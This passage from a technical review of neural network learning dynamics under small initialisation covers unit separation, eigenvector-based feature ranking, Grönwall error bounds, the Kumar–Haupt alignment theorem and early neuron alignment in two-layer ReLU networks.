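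A unit's growth time also depends on its output weight and on how much of w lies along the dominant eigenvectors, so the unit with the longest starting vector does not always grow first. These times are of order 1/δ, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they differ between units by a comparable amount, so when the first unit finishes growing, the others still need a time of order 1/δ to grow and remain at order δ. This last step is a scaling estimate, not a full proof.

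For powers above two, the separation is conjectured to persist and possibly be stronger, and a simulation with cubed activations agreed. The scalar equation also supports this. Under dw/dt = w³, a unit that starts at 0.9δ has only reached about 2δ when the leader, which starts at δ, diverges. Under dw/dt = w², the same unit has reached 9δ when the leader diverges.

Zhang and colleagues describe the weights as low-rank when the data cause the separation and sparse when the initialisation does. In their simulation of a linear network with 50 neurons, the input weights of all the neurons lay along one line after the first drop in the loss. In a quadratic network with ten neurons, one had large weights and nine had weights close to zero. At that point, a network with a single neuron could replace either one, but only the sparse quadratic network could be reduced to a single neuron by deleting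 the others.

They conjecture that whether directions or units separate in a deep network depends on the degree in each unit's own weights. A three-layer linear network has total degree 3, but a neuron in its second hidden layer contributes linearly in its own input weights, because all the neurons in that layer share the first layer's weights. Directions should therefore separate there, as they did in simulation. In linear self-attention, each head has its own key, query and value weights, so individual heads outgrow the rest.

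### Tests with width and the data spectrum

The two explanations predict different responses to changes in the network and the data. Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations on a two-layer linear network and on linear self-attention, which had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They made the three relevant singular values proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ), with a sum of one. At κ = 1 the values are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and at κ = 0 each is one third.

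| Change | Two-layer linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units, κ = 1 | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Smaller κ | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| κ = 0 | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but several remain |

The width result follows from the sizes of random draws. Among ten draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest averages 1.54 and the second largest 1.00. Among a hundred, the averages are 2.51 and 2.15. If units start at δ times these values and follow dw/dt = w², the first diverges after about 0.65/δ with ten units and 0.40/δ with a hundred. The delay between the first and second shrinks proportionally more, from about 0.35/δ to 0.07/δ. This calculation leaves out how the first unit changes the residual for the second, but it shows why adding heads speeds up learning and blurs the stages. For this reason, Zhang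 and colleagues used ten units instead of 50 in their other demonstrations with quadratic models. In the linear network, extra neurons join the same growing directions without changing how fast those directions grow.

The test at κ = 0 is more decisive, because shorter plateaus at smaller κ fit both explanations. With equal singular values, the linear network loses its only source of separation and learns all three directions in one drop. The attention heads still start at different sizes, so the attention model still learns in stages. Earlier work on linear self-attention had found plateaus even with equal eigenvalues but had not explained them. The evidence is simulated loss curves for small models with a spectrum of three values, which clearly distinguish the mechanisms but do not measure their relative importance in large networks.

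### Ranking directions for nonlinear targets

When the target is a single number, the matrix S has one row and gives only one input direction, although a nonlinear target can depend on many. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) derive a second data matrix that ranks the other directions, and apply it layer by layer in deep networks.

Consider a neuron with input weights w in some layer, and let z be the vector it receives, which is x in the first layer and the previous layer's output after that. Near zero, the slope of a smooth activation is σ′(s) ≈ c₀ + c₁s. Replacing the residual with the target and treating the later layers as a fixed factor a gives

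dw/dt ≈ a(c₀v + c₁Mw),

where v is the average of yz and M is the average of y·zzᵀ. The first term pushes every neuron along the same line. The second multiplies the component of w along an eigenvector of M by exp(ac₁λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. Since the sign of a varies between neurons, the layer as a whole favours eigenvalues that are large in absolute value.

The top eigenvector is the unit vector e for which the average of y(e·z)² is largest in absolute value. In other words, it is the feature whose square correlates best with the target. Two examples with independent standard normal inputs show what the matrix picks up:

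- If y = 2(x₁² − 1) + (x₂² − 1), then M has eigenvalue 4 along x₁, 2 along x₂ and zero elsewhere. The two relevant inputs stand out in order of importance.
- If y = x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are 1 along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ and −1 along x₁ − x₂. This matches the identity x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which builds the product from two squares.

The vector v is zero in both examples, so the correlation between target and inputs contains no information about these directions. When the target is itself a vector, v becomes a matrix, the average of yzᵀ, which in the first layer is S. Dandi and colleagues show that the hidden and output weights drive each other along the singular directions of this matrix, as in the linear network. With a ten-component target, up to ten directions can be learned this way before M is needed.

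Their theorem assumes that the layers train one after another and that each later layer starts on a strictly smaller scale than the one before. Under these assumptions, after dividing out the common factor a, the term with v is of order one, the term with M is of order δ, and all other terms are smaller. But the theorem covers only a time proportional to δ, during which all the factors exp(ac₁λt) stay close to one. The ranking by eigenvalue comes from running the same linear equation for longer. Dandi and colleagues present this longer run as a tractable surrogate for training and do not claim to have proved that it describes all of training.

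An algorithm built from the surrogate computes v and M at each layer and keeps v and the top few eigenvectors of M. It projects the data onto these vectors, then expands the result with random weights and an activation. The next layer repeats this on the new representation. No gradients pass between layers, and the algorithm fits only the output layer directly to the targets.

#### The time each direction takes

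For two-layer networks, Dandi and colleagues consider d independent standard normal inputs and a target that depends on only a few hidden directions. From M they subtract the identity multiplied by the average of y, which makes the eigenvalues zero outside those directions. A random unit starting vector has a component of only about 1/√d along any particular direction, and this overlap corresponds to δ. If it grows like exp(λt), it reaches order one after a time of about log(√d)/λ, which they write as order log(d)/λ. With d = 10,000, log(√d)/λ is 2.3 for an eigenvalue of 2 and 4.6 for an eigenvalue of 1. They conclude that the network learns the directions in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

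The time is logarithmic here because the output weight a is fixed, which makes dw/dt = 2aMw linear. If a also starts near zero and grows with w, the time is of order 1/δ, as in the earlier case.

In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) calculate learning times for this second case. They replace the individual neurons with a trainable matrix followed by a list of all products of its outputs, which reduces training to a few scalar equations. The times depend on the starting size of the first-layer weights as the growth laws predict, logarithmically for linear targets and inversely for quadratic ones. Other things being equal, a product of two inputs takes √2 times as long to learn as the square of one. An input with a quarter of the variance takes roughly twice as long to learn in a linear target and four times as long in a squared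 one.

These times agreed well with those of ordinary two-layer networks trained on a range of simple polynomial targets. The simplified model has no separate neurons, so it cannot show one outgrowing another. It still predicted the loss for the target x₁ + x₁x₂, with inputs scaled to variance one, even though neurons in the trained network visibly specialised. Its predictions were worse for targets where neurons specialised more strongly. Neurons can therefore specialise with little effect on the loss, and the shape of the loss curve alone is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it.

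#### When the leading statistic is zero

Some targets leave no signal in either v or M. One example is y = x₁³ − 3x₁ with standard normal inputs. The average of yx₁ is 3 − 3 = 0, and the average of y·xxᵀ is zero because y is an odd function. In general, whether a signal appears depends on the information exponent, which is the lowest degree of polynomial in the hidden directions that correlates with the target. The vector v reveals a direction at exponent 1, and the matrix M does at exponent 2. Here the exponent is 3, so one filtering step recovers nothing. On a finite dataset M still has a top eigenvector, but it reflects sampling noise.

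Gradient flow can still learn such a target through its cubic term, but much more slowly. The overlap m with the hidden direction grows at a rate proportional to m², so learning from a random start takes time of order √d. For d = 10,000, this is on the order of 100 time units, compared with about 5 for exponential growth.

Transforming the target can restore the signal. In the example, y²x₁² averages 42 and y²x₂² averages 6, so a matrix built with y² in place of y singles out x₁. Dandi and colleagues note that using a different loss function, or reusing the same examples, can act like such a transformation. A zero in M therefore hinders one particular training procedure but doesn't necessarily make the target unlearnable.

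Depth can also reduce the number of examples needed when the target has intermediate steps. Dandi and colleagues study a target that computes about √d hidden quadratic functions of d inputs, then a quadratic function of those, then a tanh. A method with fixed features needs on the order of d⁴ examples to beat guessing. Filtering recovers the hidden functions first, from about d^2.5 examples, which leaves a quadratic problem in far fewer variables. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped near the predicted number of examples.

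#### Evidence from images

Dandi and colleagues tested the ranking on the task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. A direction should be learnable once its correlation with the target exceeds the sampling noise, which predicts how many examples each eigenvector needs. When they compared eigenvectors computed from random subsets of the images with those from the full set, the overlaps rose sharply close to the predicted numbers. The amount of data therefore limits how many directions stand out, as do the gaps between eigenvalues. Consistent with this, keeping more directions did not always lower the test error, and the best number to keep grew or stayed the same as the dataset grew.

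A second experiment compared the selected features with those of a network trained by gradient descent, using the eight strongest directions in each hidden layer. When the layers trained one at a time, the overlap in each layer rose while that layer was training and then stayed roughly constant. This stepwise pattern disappeared when all layers trained together. The filtering algorithm matched or beat gradient descent in test error when data were scarce or gradient descent had run for only a few steps, but fell behind with more data and more steps. This would be expected if the leading correlations describe the start of feature learning but not its later refinement.

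## Bounding the error of the leading-order equation

The leading-order equation drops a term that is tiny at the start of training, but the equation can still become inaccurate later. Weights near a saddle grow exponentially or faster, and any gap between the true weights and the approximation can grow just as fast. A theorem therefore has to bound the gap that has built up by a stated time.

### Grönwall's inequality and stopping times

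Let e(t) be the distance between the true weights and the leading-order solution at time t. Both start at the same point, so e(0) = 0. The dropped term then adds new error at a rate of at most g, and the dynamics amplify the existing error at a rate of at most K times e. Together,

de/dt ≤ Ke + g.

Thomas Grönwall proved in 1919 that a quantity obeying such an inequality stays below the solution of the corresponding equation. A convenient form of the result is

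e(t) ≤ g·t·exp(Kt).

Over a fixed time interval, the error is therefore at most proportional to the dropped term, although the factor exp(Kt) can be very large.

Bounding the dropped term directly would be circular, because its size depends on the size of the true weights, which is not yet known. A stopping-time argument avoids this. It fixes a threshold and defines τ as the first time the weights reach it. Before τ the weights are below the threshold, which limits the dropped term, so Grönwall's inequality limits the error. If the resulting estimate puts the weights strictly below the threshold throughout the period of interest, τ cannot fall within that period, because the weights change continuously and cannot jump over the threshold.

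The two-weight network abx with equal weights shows the argument at work. Its equation is

da/dt = (s − a²)a,  a(0) = δ,

and dropping a² gives the linearised solution a_lin = δeˢᵗ. The error grows at a rate of at most se + |a|³. Take s = 2 and δ = 0.01, and ask how far a can be from a_lin when a_lin reaches 0.1, at t ≈ 1.15. With a threshold of 0.15, the dropped term is at most 0.15³ ≈ 0.0034. Grönwall's inequality limits the error to 0.0034 × 1.15 × 10 ≈ 0.039, so a is at most 0.139. This is below 0.15, so the weight has not reached the threshold and the error bound holds.

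### A check against the exact solution

This equation also has an exact solution, which satisfies

a/a_lin = (1 + (a_lin² − δ²)/s)^(−1/2).

When a_lin = 0.1, the true weight is 0.25% smaller, a difference of 0.00025. The estimate of 0.039 is a valid upper bound on this error, but it is about 150 times too large. Most of the excess comes from treating the dropped term as 0.0034 for the whole period, although it started at 0.000001.

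A threshold that moves with the solution does much better. Suppose that the error has never exceeded a fraction η of a_lin. Then a is at most (1 + η)a_lin, and adding up the dropped terms with their later amplification gives

|a − a_lin|/a_lin ≤ (1 + η)³a_lin²/(2s).

The assumption holds as long as the right-hand side is below η. For small a_lin, the exact relative error is about a_lin²/(2s), so the bound is too large by a factor of only (1 + η)³. The table compares the bound with the exact error for s = 2, with δ small enough to ignore.

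| a_lin | Exact error | Bound with η = 1 | Bound with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 2% | 0.33% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 18% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 18% | none | none |

A smaller tolerance η gives a tighter bound, but the bound stops applying earlier, at a_lin ≈ 0.55 for η = 0.1 compared with 0.71 for η = 1. Neither bound extends to a_lin = 1, although the linearised solution is only 18% off there. The linearised solution becomes useless soon afterwards, because it keeps growing while the true weight levels off at √2.

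The relative error depends on how large the weights have become and hardly at all on how long they took to grow. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes a_lin reach 0.1 later by 2.3 units of time, but the error at that point is still 0.25%. At a fixed time, a_lin is proportional to δ, and the relative error shrinks in proportion to δ².

### The theorem for degrees above two

Kumar and Haupt turn this reasoning into a theorem for networks that are homogeneous of degree L above 2. Fix a unit vector w₀ as the starting direction and choose a tolerance ε. The theorem provides positive constants T, B and δ̄, which depend on ε but not on δ, and a positive constant η that depends on w₀. The tolerance must be below η/2. For every δ smaller than δ̄, gradient flow from δw₀ then behaves as follows:

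- The norm of the weights is at most Bδ at all times up to T/δᴸ⁻².
- At time T/δᴸ⁻², one of two outcomes holds. Either the norm is at least ηδ/2 and the cosine of the angle between the weights and some direction u* is at least 1 − (1 + 3/η)ε, or the norm is at most 2εδ.

The direction u* is a stationary point of the correlation function N on the unit sphere, with N(u*) ≥ 0. In the second outcome, the weights have collapsed towards zero. Which outcome occurs depends only on the starting direction.

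The leading-order equation for abcx with target y = x, which is da/dt = bc, db/dt = ac, dc/dt = ab, contains all the possibilities:

- From (1, 1, 1)/√3, the weights stay equal and become infinite at t = √3.
- From (1, 1, −1)/√3, all three shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/(√3 + t).
- From about (0.5, −0.5, 0.71), the first two decay to zero and the third settles at 0.5. The direction converges to (0, 0, 1), a stationary point where N is zero.

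The last two cases require two weights to be exactly equal in size. Otherwise, the smallest weight passes through zero and changes sign, N becomes positive, and the weights grow. A random start therefore almost never collapses in this network. When Kumar and Haupt searched for stationary points numerically, they used only starts with positive N, from which the leading-order solution always grows without limit.

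The theorem does little to narrow down which stationary point the weights approach, and it could be a saddle of N instead of a maximum. In the paper's degree-3 experiment, only one of the 20 neurons still had noticeable weights by the time the direction settled. This fits the separation between units in networks that are quadratic in a unit's input weights. The paper also proves that, for networks of any depth built from ReLUs or powers of ReLUs, N always has stationary points at which every hidden weight matrix has rank one. In 30 random trials for each of several two- and three-layer networks, gradient ascent on N always reached hidden matrices that were very nearly of rank one. Why it tends to reach these points is an open question.

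The theorem's time window also ends well before the weights escape. When it ends, the weights are still of order δ and the loss has barely changed. Above degree 2, the window still covers a fixed share of the plateau, because the weights spend most of the plateau within a small multiple of their starting size.

### Steps of the proof

Kumar and Haupt first study the leading-order solution u on its own. As u moves, the value of N at its direction û never decreases, and N is bounded on the unit sphere, so N(û) approaches a limit. The direction might still drift forever through a region of the sphere where N is nearly constant. They rule this out with a version of the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the length of the remaining path in terms of how much N(û) still has to rise. The inequality requires the network to be definable, a technical condition that standard networks satisfy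 and that excludes endlessly oscillating functions. The limiting direction must be stationary, since otherwise N(û) would keep rising and eventually exceed its maximum on the sphere.

If N(u) is ever positive, u becomes infinite at a finite time T*. The comparison with the true weights has to end earlier, so the proof uses a time T before T* at which the cosine between u and u* has reached 1 − ε. A smaller ε requires a T closer to T*, where u is larger.

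The next step compares u with the rescaled true weights s, whose equation differs only by the term δᴸH(s) in the residual. Let τ be the first time at which ‖s − u‖ = ε, and suppose that τ comes no later than T. Until τ, both solutions stay inside a ball of radius B. Inside this ball, the network's gradient changes by at most K times the distance between two points. For the squared loss, this gives

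½ d‖s − u‖²/dt ≤ K‖y‖·‖s − u‖² + εDδᴸ,

where D is a constant that depends on the network, the data and B. By Grönwall's inequality,

‖s(τ) − u(τ)‖² ≤ 2εDδᴸT·exp(2K‖y‖T).

For a suitable choice of δ̄, the right-hand side is at most ε²/2 whenever δ is below δ̄. But the left-hand side equals ε² by the definition of τ, which is a contradiction. So τ comes after T, and s stays within ε of u for the whole period. Multiplying s by δ and changing back to the original time variable gives the theorem. The same proof applies to the logistic loss, because it only requires the derivative of the loss to change at a limited rate.

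#### A numerical example of the threshold

For abcx, all these constants are easy to compute. Let the weights start in the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The leading-order solution is then

u(t) = (sec(t/√2), sec(t/√2), tan(t/√2))/√2,

which becomes infinite at t ≈ 2.22 and whose direction approaches (1, 1, 1)/√3.

| ε | T | Norm of u at T | δ̄ from the proof | Largest δ for which ‖s − u‖ ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
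| 0.01 | 1.15 | 1.6 | 0.028 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 1.61 | 2.8 | 0.0006 | 0.057 |

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the theorem guarantees that at time 57 the norm is at most 0.033 and the cosine is at least 0.96. The proof's threshold is ten times stricter than necessary in the first row and about a hundred times stricter in the second. Much of this excess comes from the exponential factor, which rises from about 78 in the first row to 38,000 in the second. Grönwall's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the dynamics amplify every error at the maximum rate, but in this example the dropped term only slows the weights down along the same path.

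### The obstacle in deep ReLU networks

The comparison fails if there is no finite K, which is the case in ReLU networks because their gradients jump. For example, if dz/dt = 1 for z > 0 and dz/dt = −1 for z < 0, solutions that start at 0.000001 and −0.000001 are about 2 apart after one unit of time. They would still be about 2 apart if they started even closer together on opposite sides of zero.

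In a ReLU network, s and u can end up on opposite sides of the boundary at which a training input activates a neuron, so that input contributes to one gradient and not to the other. Kumar and Haupt note that the two solutions start close together, but cannot show that a smaller δ keeps them close for long enough. If the gradients on both sides push the weights across the boundary in the same direction, both solutions cross at nearly the same time and remain close. The difficulty arises at boundaries where the gradients on both sides push the weights away from the boundary.

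The squared ReLU avoids the problem because its slope, 2max(z, 0), is continuous, even though it has a kink at zero. The proof does not cover ordinary deep ReLU networks, but their weights may still align.

### Gradient descent as power iteration

Practical training takes steps of finite size. The earlier paper *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) analyses this case for a model that reconstructs an n × n matrix XXᵀ of low rank r* from a limited number of measurements. Each measurement yᵢ is the inner product of XXᵀ with a known symmetric matrix Aᵢ. The model is UUᵀ, where U has n rows and r columns, and r may be much larger than r*.

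If Aᵢ = xᵢxᵢᵀ, the model is a two-layer neural network with r neurons, squared activations and output weights fixed at one, since its output is the sum of (uⱼ·xᵢ)² over the columns uⱼ of U. The theorem requires better-behaved measurements than these, such as random Gaussian matrices.

Let M be the average of yᵢAᵢ, and let Mₜ be the same average with the model's current outputs in place of the yᵢ. Gradient descent with step size μ follows

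Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ + μ(M − Mₜ)Uₜ.

If U starts at δ times a random matrix G, then Mₜ is initially of order δ². Dropping it gives

Ũₜ = (I + μM)ᵗ·δG.

This is power iteration, a standard method for finding the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying by it repeatedly. Each step multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + μλ, so the components with the largest eigenvalues soon dominate.

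Stöger and Soltanolkotabi bound the error with a stopping-time argument like the one for the scalar equation. They follow the two sequences until the error first exceeds the size of Ũₜ itself. Up to that step, Uₜ is at most twice as large as Ũₜ, which limits the dropped terms. Summing these terms with their later amplification gives

‖Uₜ − Ũₜ‖ ≤ (4/λ₁)·C·δ³(1 + μλ₁)³ᵗ,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of M and C depends on G, on min(r, n) and on how much the measurements distort lengths. The scalar bound with η = 1 has the same form, (4/s)·δ³e³ˢᵗ. The approximation is valid for about log(1/δ)/log(1 + μλ₁) steps, apart from a constant. By then the weights have reached a size that does not depend on δ.

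#### An explicit condition on the starting scale

The approximation must hold long enough for U to align with all r* relevant directions. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of X, and let q = min(r, n). When r is at least 2r*, the condition is, up to an unspecified absolute constant,

δ ≤ ‖X‖·min{ q^(1/4)·n^(−3/4)·κ^(−1/2)·(2κ²√(n/q))^(−6κ²), 1/(κ⁷n) }.

The exponent −6κ² makes this condition demanding. With n = r = 200 and the unknown constant set to one, the largest permitted δ is about 0.001·‖X‖ for κ = 1 and about 10⁻²³·‖X‖ for κ = 2.

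The exponent contains κ² because the components grow at different rates. The largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is κ² times the smallest non-zero one, so by the time the slowest relevant component has outgrown the irrelevant ones by a factor R, the fastest has grown by a factor of about R^(κ²). The fastest component must still be small at that point, so δ has to be below about R^(−κ²). Any proof that uses the leading-order equation until every relevant direction has aligned needs this condition. Training does not necessarily fail with a larger δ, because the slower directions may still align after the fastest one has stopped growing.

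A special case supports this reading. If U is square and G is orthonormal, part of U lines up exactly with X from the start, so no alignment phase is needed. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi then only need δ to be below a constant times σ/(κ²n), where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of X. For κ = 2 and n = 200, this bound is about 0.0006·‖X‖, with the constant again set to one.

Lowering δ does not remove the error that comes from having too few measurements. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvectors of M, which are close to those of XXᵀ only if there are enough measurements. For Gaussian measurements, the theorem requires on the order of n·r*²·κ⁸. In an experiment with n = 200, r* = 5 and 10,000 measurements, gradient descent and power iteration initially approached the leading eigenvectors of M at the same rate. Late in training, the angle between U and these eigenvectors grew again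 as U moved towards the true matrix.

The bound on the early phase also leads to a bound on the final reconstruction error, which is at most of order δ^(21/16) after a number of steps that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. Reducing the initialisation scale δ tenfold therefore lowers the error bound about twentyfold. In simulations with r = 180, both the training error and the reconstruction error fell when δ was 0.001. With δ = 0.5, the training error fell to the limit of numerical precision while the reconstruction error barely changed, as expected in the lazy regime.

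These results tightened a 2018 analysis by Li, Ma and Zhang, which covered only square U with an orthonormal initialisation. Its condition on the measurements became stricter as δ shrank, so an arbitrarily small initialisation would have required arbitrarily many measurements. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi removed that dependence and allowed any r ≥ r*.

### Kinds of threshold

The two theorems give different kinds of information about how small δ must be. Kumar and Haupt prove that a suitable δ̄ exists, and their proof contains a formula for it, but the formula uses T and B, which are known only after solving the leading-order equation from the particular starting direction. Solving it was easy for three weights but is rarely possible for a realistic network. The matrix-reconstruction condition depends only on the problem's dimensions and singular values, apart from an absolute constant. That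 constant is unknown, so the condition shows how the threshold scales but doesn't give a value to use in practice.

Because the result only shows that a threshold exists for each fixed network, the threshold may also shrink as the network gets wider. In a degree-3 network with m neurons and a random starting vector w₀ of norm one, each neuron starts with weights of about 1/√m, so T is roughly of order √m. The factor exp(2K‖y‖T) in the formula for δ̄ grows exponentially with T, and the guaranteed threshold shrinks accordingly. This shrinkage comes from comparing all the weights at once under worst-case amplification, so it does not mean that wide networks need such a small start.

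In matrix reconstruction, the number of columns r plays the role of the width, and here a wider model makes the condition easier to satisfy. For n = 200, r* = 5 and κ = 1, again with the constant set to one, the permitted δ rises from about 6.5 × 10⁻⁸·‖X‖ at r = 10 to 0.001·‖X‖ at r = 200, and it does not change beyond r = n. These values use the width-corrected convention. A random U with more columns overlaps more evenly with the relevant directions, and in the experiments it also aligned with them in fewer steps. The condition becomes stricter as the matrix size n increases.

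A proof can also avoid dependence on width by bounding the total output and then applying Grönwall's inequality to one neuron at a time. This works because the neurons of a two-layer network interact only through the residual. Boursier and Flammarion use the width-corrected convention for their width-independent threshold. Under this convention, the total output of a two-layer ReLU network is initially at most of order δ² for any number of neurons.

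## ReLU networks: alignment to a finite set of directions

Kumar and Haupt's error bound does not cover ReLU networks because their gradients jump. In a two-layer ReLU network, however, the leading-order equation is linear between jumps, so a proof can follow each neuron from one linear piece to the next.

### Activation cones and extremal vectors

A neuron aσ(w·x) is active on a training input xₖ if w·xₖ is positive. While the network's output is negligible, its weights follow

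da/dt = w·D(w),  dw/dt = aD(w),

where D(w) is the sum of yₖxₖ over the inputs on which the neuron is active, divided by the total number of inputs n. The vector D(w) depends on w only through the list of active inputs. All weight vectors that give the same signs to w·x₁, …, w·xₙ form an activation cone, and D is constant within it.

If w·xₖ = 0 for some k, the ReLU has no single slope there, and xₖ can enter the sum with any weight between 0 and 1. The convention is to choose the weights that make D(w) shortest. The boundary sets where some w·xₖ = 0 count as separate cones with fewer dimensions.

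Apart from a factor of n, the neuron's share of the correlation function is a·G(w), where

G(w) = w·D(w) = average of yₖσ(w·xₖ).

During alignment, neurons with positive output weights ("positive neurons") move on the unit sphere to increase G, and those with negative output weights ("negative neurons") move to decrease it. A non-zero vector D(w) is extremal if D(w) or −D(w) lies in the same cone as w. Up to length, extremal vectors are the directions at which G is stationary and D is non-zero.

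Each cone contains at most one such direction. Within a cone, D is fixed and G(w) = w·D, a linear function whose only stationary points on the sphere are D/‖D‖ and −D/‖D‖. Every w·xₖ has opposite signs at these two points, so they cannot both lie in the cone.

For example, one dataset in Boursier and Flammarion's experiments has three inputs, −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with targets 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A second input coordinate, fixed at 1, provides a bias term, so each weight vector is two-dimensional.

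| Angle of w | Active points | Angle of D | Length of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7° to 27° | Third | 83° | 0.27 |
| 27° to 37° | Second and third | 87° | 0.30 |
| 37° to 173° | All | 111° | 0.71 |
| 173° to 207° | First and second | 126° | 0.50 |
| 207° to 217° | First | 127° | 0.46 |
| 217° to 353° | None | None | 0 |

Only the cone from 37° to 173° contains its own D, and no cone contains its own −D, so the dataset has only one extremal vector, at 111°.

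A positive neuron with a = ‖w‖ that starts at −7°, just inside the first cone, turns towards 83°. It leaves the cone at 27° and then turns towards 87° until it enters the cone where all points are active. The neuron reaches that cone after about 3.1 units of time and is within 5° of the extremal vector after another 4.0 units. Inside each cone, dw/dt is parallel to D, so the component of w perpendicular to D stays fixed while the component along D grows. Over the whole turn, the norm of w grows only about fifteenfold, for example from 0.001 to 0.015. Negative neurons shrink and turn towards the cone with no active points. A neuron in that cone has zero gradient and never moves again, so it is called dead.

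With n inputs in d dimensions, there are at most on the order of nᵈ cones, and most contain no extremal vector. According to Boursier and Flammarion, earlier analyses that followed training to the end typically involved one or two extremal vectors, and one study involved four. But if all inputs are perpendicular to each other, which requires d ≥ n, there are about 2ⁿ extremal vectors.

### The limit of vanishing weights

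Maennel and colleagues introduced this description in 2018 and concluded that, for given data, the trained network's function approaches one of finitely many functions as δ goes to zero, whatever the width. Each of these functions comes from training a small network that starts with one tiny neuron along each vector in some set of extremal vectors. If the n inputs lie on a line, each function is piecewise linear with at most 2n + 1 kinks. Once a neuron has aligned, its norm grows like exp(‖D‖t), so clusters with larger ‖D‖ become large first.

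In a network trained on samples from a W-shaped function, the kinks gathered at the bends of the W, so the complexity of the fit depended on the function and not on the number of samples. Networks were also trained on MNIST by adding one neuron at a time, as the small-δ limit suggests. Their test accuracy was close to that of ordinary training when there were many examples, but clearly different when there were few.

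Maennel and colleagues call the last steps of their argument a "physicist's proof". They bound the alignment time in the idealised system, where the output is exactly zero, but do not derive from that bound how small δ must be. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, consider this a serious gap. The idealised system is accurate only for a time of order log(1/δ), so a proof has to show that the neurons align within that time.

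### Alignment from a non-zero start

Boursier and Flammarion closed this gap for general data. They use the width-corrected scale δ/√m and require |aⱼ| ≥ ‖wⱼ‖ at the start. Gradient flow keeps aⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² constant, so the output weights never change sign. Let D_max be the largest length of D(w) over all w, and choose a number ε between 0 and ⅓. If G has no saddle on the sphere and δ is below a threshold, the following holds for the early phase, which lasts until

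τ = ε·log(1/δ)/D_max.

- **Norms:** up to time τ, each |aⱼ| stays between δ^(2ε) and δ^(−2ε) times its starting value, and ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ |aⱼ|.
- **Directions:** at time τ, every neuron that the theorem covers is in one of three states. It is dead, it points exactly opposite to its D, or it satisfies

w·D/a ≥ ‖D‖ − C·δ^(ε‖D‖/D_max).

Since w·D/a is at most ‖D‖, this inequality forces w/a towards D as δ shrinks. Positive neurons end near local maxima of G and negative neurons near local minima. With ε = ¼, the network's output at time τ is still at most of order δ.

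The threshold on δ depends on the data but not on the width. The proof bounds the total output using the sum of all aⱼ². While this sum is small, each |aⱼ| grows at a rate only slightly above D_max, so Grönwall's inequality limits its growth before τ to a factor of less than δ^(−2ε). The sum therefore stays below δ^(2−4ε) for any number of neurons.

#### The equation for the direction

The second part of the proof tracks the ratio w/a. The leading-order equation gives

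d(w/a)/dt = D − (w·D/a)(w/a).

Taking the inner product with D and writing f = w·D/a and c = ‖D‖ gives

f′ = c² − f²,

with solution f(t) = c·tanh(c(t − t₀)). Inside a cone, f therefore approaches c exponentially fast. When the neuron crosses into another cone, c jumps but f does not, because G is continuous.

In a cone that does not contain its own D, the neuron cannot point along D, so f stays below c by a fixed margin. If f also starts above −c by a margin, it rises at some minimum rate. Since f cannot exceed D_max, the neuron must either die or reach a cone where it can settle, after a time that does not depend on δ. The solution above then describes the rest of the alignment.

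The actual residuals differ from the targets by order δ^(2−4ε), which shifts every D slightly. If the data come from a continuous distribution, extremal vectors almost surely lie strictly inside their cones, so a small enough shift does not move them out. Boursier and Flammarion consider this stability argument the technical part of the proof.

#### Neurons that the theorem leaves out

A neuron that starts almost opposite to D has f close to −c, where f′ is nearly zero. If a = ‖w‖, w starts 1° from −D, and the neuron stays in one cone, w takes 4.7/c units of time to become perpendicular to D. Starting ten times closer to −D adds 2.3/c. The theorem therefore excludes neurons within a chosen margin of −D, and a smaller margin requires a smaller δ. In a very wide network, a small fraction of neurons always falls within the margin. The theorem also assumes that a weight vector that reaches zero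 stays there.

The assumption about saddles is made for a similar reason, since a neuron near a saddle of G can turn arbitrarily slowly or leave a cone boundary at a time the equations do not determine. Saddles never arise with two-dimensional data, and they did not arise in the earlier analyses that followed training to the end. For data with saddles, Boursier and Flammarion prove a weaker version of the result that covers only neurons with f > 0 at the start and excludes solutions that spontaneously leave a boundary.

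Some neurons fail to align in practice. In experiments on a four-point target, *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) found two dominant groups of directions after 80,000 epochs of training from a small initialisation, but some active neurons with small weights still pointed in scattered directions.

The theorem's constants are much too pessimistic to set δ in practice. For the three-point dataset above, the proof's formula gives a C of about 10²⁴, even for neurons that start far from −D. The alignment bound is then uninformative unless δ is below about 10⁻⁷⁰. C is this large mostly because one estimate allows neurons about 75 units of time to reach the right cone, whereas neurons with |a| = ‖w‖ need at most 3.1.

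Several later papers extend the analysis beyond gradient flow with a single output:

- *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) treats gradient descent with finite steps on a linear target. With high probability, the angle between a neuron and the target direction falls below a constant after a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size.
- *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) covers training on one example at a time. A single example can give a misleading gradient, so the proof groups the updates into blocks.
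- *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) covers networks with several outputs on well-separated classes, and again finds an alignment phase of order log(1/δ).

For more than two layers, the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes the corresponding questions as largely open.

### Alignment time for well-separated data

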